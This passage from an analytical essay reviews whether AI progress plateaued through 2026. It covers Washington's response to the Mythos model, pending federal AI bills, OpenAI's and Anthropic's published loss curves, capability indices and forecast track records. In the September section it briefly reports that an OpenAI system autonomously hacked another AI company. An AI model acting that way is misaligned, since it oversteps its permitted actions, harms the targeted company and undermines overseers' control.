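Platformer attributed Washington's change of course to Mythos. Its columnist disclosed having a fiancé who worked at Anthropic, but other accounts agree. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* says that Mythos was the first model to cause panic and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since matched it. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), refers to models that can find unknown flaws and write working attacks with little human help.

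Officials already had METR's task-length chart and the British institute's trend for cybersecurity tasks, but neither seems to have had a comparable effect on the White House. To act on a trend chart, an official has to believe that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the trend will continue. An official can act on a flaw in a particular operating system without assuming either. The system's maker can confirm the flaw and has to fix it, and a bank that uses the system has a reason to call the Treasury.

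Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took concerns about Mythos and the financial sector to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who was receptive and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Amazon later took concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent. Bessent also looked beyond cyberattacks, telling the Wall Street Journal that the ultimate threat was someone using biological data to produce something ten times worse than Covid.

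A demonstration shows what one model can do, usually under favorable conditions, but gives little indication of how fast later models will improve. Laws also take time to write and bring into force, so a government that waits for proof of a dangerous ability will have to improvise, as Washington did. The trend chart would have been more useful for planning, although it would have understated the change. The Decoder reported that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were so far above AISI's earlier trend that reliable forecasting had become uncertain.

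David Sacks's departure also made the change easier. He had already left his White House post for an advisory council by the time officials were drafting the order. Transformer reports that he led the attempts to stop it, and that its signing was a victory for Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If Sacks had still been in charge, the draft that Trump pulled might never have been revived. But his departure does not explain why officials wanted such an order.

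Platformer reported that public anger over data centers was putting the administration at odds with its own voters. Foreign regulation seems to have mattered mainly as an example. Officials told the New York Times that an American review might resemble one being developed in Britain, where several government bodies would check that AI models met safety standards. None of these reports describes a foreign law compelling Washington to change its policy.

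### Opposition without a plateau

Sacks responded to the June interventions by recalling that Trump had declared a global AI race a year earlier and said the way to win was to support innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote. In August 2025, he had pointed to similar benchmark scores and unfulfilled predictions of a take-off. He now relied on the race, which is a stronger argument if models are improving quickly.

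The race argument depends on how much of the lead over China a review would use up. In early June, Transformer cited an evaluation that put DeepSeek's newest model about three to six months behind the leading Western models in general ability and cybersecurity risk. A 30-day delay would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead, and less in practice, because a developer can keep working on its next model during the review. An open-ended suspension like Anthropic's could use up far more. Later that month, Axios reported two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up on cybersecurity. If those were right, holding back American models would do less to keep cyber capabilities from attackers, and would leave defenders with fewer tools.

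The same findings also undercut the convergence argument. Sacks had welcomed close competition between developers as protection against any one of them dominating. The developers were still close in 2026, but officials saw this as a reason for urgency, because other companies would soon match what one company's model could do.

In *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier 2026), Kevin Frazier, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted the evidence about Mythos and GPT-5.5 and thought the public did not need immediate access to tools with such advanced hacking abilities. But he objected on legal grounds to the president vetting models before release, arguing that Congress had never granted that power and that its inaction did not amount to permission. He wanted Congress to pass a law for any mandatory vetting, with expiry dates and regular reviews so that the law would not be stuck with "yesterday's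 threat models". His proposal is more persuasive than a general call for delay because it provides a way to change the rules if the evidence changes.

### September: companies ask for rules

By September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were all calling for more government oversight. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Trump was leading the opposition to them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had just opened an investigation into OpenAI because one of its AI systems had autonomously hacked another AI company.

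Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, a claim the June export controls partly supported. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said the companies could "self-police", but that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on development. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports both men's remarks.

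Johnson applied the logic of a race only to countries, but it applies to companies too. If the United States would fall behind by slowing down alone, so would OpenAI or Anthropic. A company may therefore sincerely want a rule that also binds its rivals, but be unwilling to follow it alone. It may also want a weak rule that prevents a stronger one. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticized a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, and argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

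Many in Congress doubted their own ability to act. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, did not expect a vote soon. Senator Rick Scott of Florida listed things that Congress had failed to do, including passing a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

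On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media urged the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition cited the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

The White House chose a voluntary approach instead. On 29 September, after a summit with technology executives, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The executives signed a separate accord, which Leong (2026) describes in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference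 for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The new name is not evidence of what models can do, but it does not fit well with the claim that AI had stalled. A year earlier, Krishnan had dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent.

### The bills pending in December

Representative Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in 2025, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan and others in July. He argued that AI was "advancing rapidly" and that regulation had to keep pace, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Roll Call described the pair's measure as blocking state laws on AI development for three years, compared with the moratorium's ten. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act,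 but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with two other major proposals on 4 December. None of the three is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
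| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, possible limits on the growth of capabilities, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

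Hashim and colleagues say Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act in effect formalizes what the administration was already doing. If so, the choice is partly between a licensing system with published rules and one without them. Published rules would address part of Ball's complaint about secrecy, but not his objection to licensing.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. It would let CAISI require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set bounds, or to maintain a specified level of human oversight over its research. If capabilities had truly plateaued, a limit on their growth would have almost no effect on companies. The bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor is a Republican. Most of its measures would begin 18 months after it passed. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four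 to seven months, as METR measured up to 2025, it would grow to between six and 23 times its starting level in that period.

Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January, which may improve the bills' chances, but Trump could still veto them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### Who still argued from a plateau

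By 2026, it was hard to find a prominent opponent of frontier AI rules who still cited a plateau in AI scaling as a reason against them. Trump and Johnson dismissed the danger, but Johnson's warning about China shows that he assumed there was still an advantage to win. The writer Ed Zitron remained a well-known sceptic of the industry. In May the journalist Kelsey Piper accused him of making many claims that things were impossible and of pretending that nobody knew how people used AI. The dispute was about whether AI is useful, and Piper's criticism did not concern regulation.

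The positions people took after Mythos appeared suggest that belief in a plateau had not been the main reason for opposing rules. Sacks had come closer than most officials to making the plateau argument, and he still opposed restrictions. Frazier and Obernolte moved toward federal rules, but neither had relied on a plateau in 2025.

People rarely abandon a policy when one argument for it fails, so the persistence of regulation's opponents does not prove that the plateau argument never mattered to them. But they did not need new arguments in 2026, because their main ones in 2025 were already the race with China, conflicting state laws and the burden on developers.

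The plateau claim may have had more influence on officials with no settled view, if the anecdotes about Washington's reaction to GPT-5 are right. Mythos was announced eight months after GPT-5 launched. The administration could have used that time to develop the cybersecurity tests that its June order required agencies to produce in 60 days.

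## What the record to December 2026 shows

The people who argued over Orion in November 2024 did not know the new models' pretraining loss or how much compute went into them. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models (models that have only been pretrained) since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He conceded that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

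### OpenAI's loss before and after February 2026

Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analysed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

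The two rates are easier to understand as changes in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. In the slow period, loss fell by 0.022 a year, which multiplied perplexity by e^−0.022, or 0.978, a drop of about 2.2% a year. The faster rate, 0.156 a year, multiplies perplexity by 0.856, a drop of about 14.4% a year.

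The slow rate is an average of one large step and a long flat stretch. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 a loss of about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). That drop of 0.08 is nearly as large as the entire fall in METR's line up to February 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI has since trained models with a loss below 0.8. Pachocki reported that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. A model at that level typically gives the right token a probability of 47%, compared with 40% for GPT-4.

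The size of the change is uncertain because there are so few models. METR put it at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubted that, but noted that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

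OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may explain part of the flat stretch. If the new tokenizer packs the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before would have a higher average loss per token, about 1.01 instead of 0.91. Mowshowitz passed on a concern that OpenAI had not corrected for the switch, in which case some real progress after GPT-4 would not show up. The sample is also all code, so a developer can improve a model's score by adding more code to its training data.

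OpenAI may have fallen behind in pretraining and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) called this the hypothesis to beat and criticized METR for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then a model code-named Spud arrived around March 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's hypothesis, the company had fixed its problems and had plenty of unused computing power, so it could train several larger models in quick succession. gw did not claim to be certain of this.

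A rough calculation supports gw. If OpenAI had quadrupled its pretraining compute every year after GPT-4, Kaplan's exponent implies that its loss would have reached 0.76 after about 2.6 years, in late 2025. OpenAI reached that level in 2026. By this measure, the steep fall brought its loss roughly back to where steady scaling would have put it. The exponent comes from much smaller models trained on different text, so the dates could easily be off by a year.

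### What the flat years mean for the reports about Orion

OpenAI's curve plots loss against time, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute, so the curve does not prove that the reports of 2024 were right and that pretraining stalled until 2026. Two companies could both start at GPT-4's loss of 0.91 and have identical returns to compute, following Kaplan's exponent, yet produce different curves. If one keeps its pretraining compute constant for three years, its loss stays at 0.91. If the other quadruples its compute every year, it ends with 64 times as much and its loss falls to about 0.74. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's figures as confirmation of the title, but also wanted to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI has not published.

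For much of the flat period, OpenAI had chosen not to make GPT-5 much bigger than earlier models, so GPT-5's performance doesn't show what a larger base model would have done.

GPT-4.5 is the exception and the most important point on the curve. Altman said in February 2025 that this was the model OpenAI had called Orion internally. It was larger than its predecessors, and Don't Worry About the Vase puts its loss at the same level as that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So the model whose reportedly disappointing results set off the plateau story had improved on GPT-4 in pretraining, and OpenAI took about a year to match its loss with a mainline release.

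GPT-4.5 probably disappointed partly because o1 was already better. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale combining many benchmarks, GPT-4.5 scored 137, seven points above the GPT-4o of November 2024. But o1 had scored 142 two months before GPT-4.5 came out. OpenAI had spent heavily on a better base model and found that reasoning training on an older one produced larger gains. That was a good commercial reason to stop enlarging base models for a while, even if scaling them had not hit a limit.

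Whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as the scaling law predicts is still unknown, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train the model. Kaplan's exponent would take GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to about 0.84 with five times the compute and about 0.81 with ten times. A loss of 0.84 would therefore match the prediction if GPT-4.5 used five times the compute, but would be well short of it if the model used ten times. The claim that Claude 3.5 Opus had underperformed for its size also remains untested because the necessary figures are not public.

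Sutskever's worry about data also looks less serious now, because developers kept getting better at choosing what to take from the one internet they had. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public training recipes and datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs used only 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, and Patel and Han tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, so the study cannot settle what happens at the frontier.

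### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's cautions

Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published a loss curve that runs from Claude 1 to internal models, including Mythos Preview. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 paper is the source of the exponent used above, is now the company's chief science officer. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of different companies' curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

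METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thought part of the reason might be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This difference bears on the plateau claim because a general limit on pretraining in 2024 should have affected both companies. Anthropic's spokesperson told Booth in November 2024 that the company saw no deviation from the scaling laws, and Anthropic's loss curve is consistent with that.

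Kaplan mainly cautioned that loss leaves out the second stage of training. Large-scale reinforcement learning had produced big gains in capability, including on the ECI, with almost no change in loss. In the clearest example, from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. (Epoch's table from late 2025 lists them at about 129 and 147.) A gap of around 20 points also separates Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

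This matters for policy because Pachocki wanted to use loss to slow AI development. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan was keen to work on shared measures but saw drawbacks in this one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover supported the proposal as a start in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), but listed ways around it. For example, a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They also thought existing base models might already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

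A limit on loss has much the same weakness as a threshold based on pretraining compute. In 2024 people cited secondhand accounts of a company's pretraining results as a sign that AI progress was slowing, but in 2026 the company's chief scientist published the results to argue for slowing AI development.

### Capability scores and task lengths

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster around April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% that October. If these dates are right, AI capabilities were already accelerating when the first report about Orion appeared.

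Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding by fitting eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date and checking how well each predicted the following months. On three of four measures, progress had clearly sped up. A pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch suggested that developers had not trained for such conditions. The other three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

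The acceleration was also less industry-wide than the headline figure suggests. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separated the ECI scores by company and found that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. On this reading, each company got a single boost when it scaled up reasoning training. That would count against a plateau up to 2026, but also against the idea that progress keeps accelerating, because a company can adopt a given method only once.

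Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 by November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, a record that Epoch reported in its newsletter two days later. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week. In November 2024, when Andreessen spoke of a ceiling, the best score in Epoch's later table was about 136. A statistical model sets the spacing of ECI scores, so 20 points near the top may not represent the same improvement as 20 points lower down, but a ceiling would have shown up with any sensible spacing.

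Time horizons show a similar pattern until early 2026 and then become hard to use. Understanding AI reports a rise from about three hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which was twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2 two months before. Two doublings in six months is slightly faster than the 3.5 months per doubling that *METR Time Horizons* gives for recent models. In *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a member of METR's team had projected that models would manage month-long tasks, or 167 hours of work, by the end of 2027 if the recent pace held and by the end of 2029 at the older, slower pace. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, models would reach 167 hours in about May 2027 at the recent pace and April 2028 at the older one.

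Those dates rest on a task set that no longer includes long enough tasks. METR considers its own figures above 16 hours unreliable, and Opus 4.6 was already close to that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's tasks are also well specified and easy to score, unlike most work.

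ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remained untested.

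Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's loss hardly moved while capability scores rose faster. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break in trend. Techkoll describes a possible explanation that METR offered on 5 December. Models may differ both in the quality of their base model and in how well they use extra output, meaning the tokens they write while working through a problem. Benchmarks let models write freely, so an improvement in either raises the score. On this account, OpenAI mainly improved the use of extra output in the first period and the base model in 2026. METR called this a hypothesis and published it as a note, which gets less review than its reports. If it is right, a flat loss curve need not mean flat capabilities, nor a steep one a sudden leap.

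### How the forecasts did

Forecasts provide another check, because a person who believed in a plateau in 2025 should have predicted small gains for 2026. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so Sacks and Marcus had some grounds for discounting what executives promised.

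Todd expected more progress than most people did, but he still predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September. Revenue forecasts were closer. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion in July. These results are evidence that most people underestimated the pace of progress, but neither figure measures danger, and revenue depends on prices and investment as well as on what models can do.

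The year's most striking example came from mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof took up 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is hard to reconcile with a ceiling on what these systems can do. But mathematics is the one subject where checking is perfect, so the proof is weak evidence about work that nobody can check that way.

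### What the sceptics still have right

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from Epoch AI, which also maintains the ECI. In November 2026 it gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of its employees. Its report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met the standard on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in systems meant to check their own work.

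Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models roughly tie on the ECI. A buyer or official who relied on the index would have thought them interchangeable. The gap is also relevant to Sacks's convergence argument, because similar benchmark scores were his main evidence that developers were close together.

The tasks came from one research group, so they are a narrow sample, and the standard was high. However, two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analyzing a data center. An average score of 82%, with no task fully up to standard, suggests that a person would have to finish the work, much like the code METR examined in 2025, which often passed its tests but was still not fit to merge.

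Google researchers found another weakness, which is that leading models answer easy questions inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, consists of 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

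Small failure rates like these add up in long jobs. A model that gets each of 20 simple steps right 97% of the time completes all 20 without a mistake only about 54% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Models do catch some of their own errors, so the true figure should be higher. Even so, a system that can help prove a famous theorem may not be reliable enough to manage a hospital's appointments unsupervised.

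Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the broader argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. They also argue, as Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2025, that how quickly AI changes the world will depend more on people and organizations than on the technology.

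In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left, or none. They and Bommasani, a lead writer of California's expert report, now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, so the most careful sceptical position at the end of 2026 does not include a plateau. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence would follow.

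It is also a poor argument for leaving frontier models unregulated, and the three do not use it as one. They want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against the risks. The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is least reassuring in cybersecurity, where Mythos alarmed officials the most. An attack on a computer either works or does not, so a model can practice against an automatic check, in training and in use. Biology should be harder, because testing a plan requires a slow experiment.

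### The claims against the evidence

Two of the verdicts below are closer than the others. Krishnan was right that AGI had not arrived soon after August 2025, and Epoch's test of its own work suggests that it still had not by November 2026. But he said that the idea of imminent AGI had been effectively proven wrong. The ECI rose by 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, faster than its previous trend, and someone who had thought AGI likely by 2028 had little reason to give up that view. His claim was therefore wrong, even if AGI turns out to be decades away.

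The argument against compute thresholds was accurate for 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning and inference produced most of the gains and OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed. It was less accurate for 2026, when larger improvements in pretraining resumed. By then, California and the EU had both begun to count reinforcement learning compute toward their thresholds, so the main remaining gaps are inference and distillation.

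| Claim | Who made it, and when | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining has hit a wall | Sutskever and Wang, November 2024 | Failed | GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4; OpenAI's loss fell about 0.156 a year after February 2026, and Anthropic's had kept falling before that |
| Leading models share a ceiling | Andreessen, November 2024 | Failed | The best ECI score rose from about 136 to 174 in two years, though the leaders stayed close together |
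| Near-term AGI is disproven | Krishnan, August 2025 | Failed | Progress after GPT-5 beat the earlier trend; AGI had not arrived, but no result ruled it out |
| Benchmarks overstate usefulness | METR and other researchers, 2025 | Held | No model met Epoch's standard for its own staff on any task, and consistency on easy questions was well below single-try scores |
| Compute thresholds miss the source of capability | Hooker, July 2024; Caputo, 2025 | Partly held | o3 far outscored GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss, but pretraining gains returned in 2026 and some laws now count later training |
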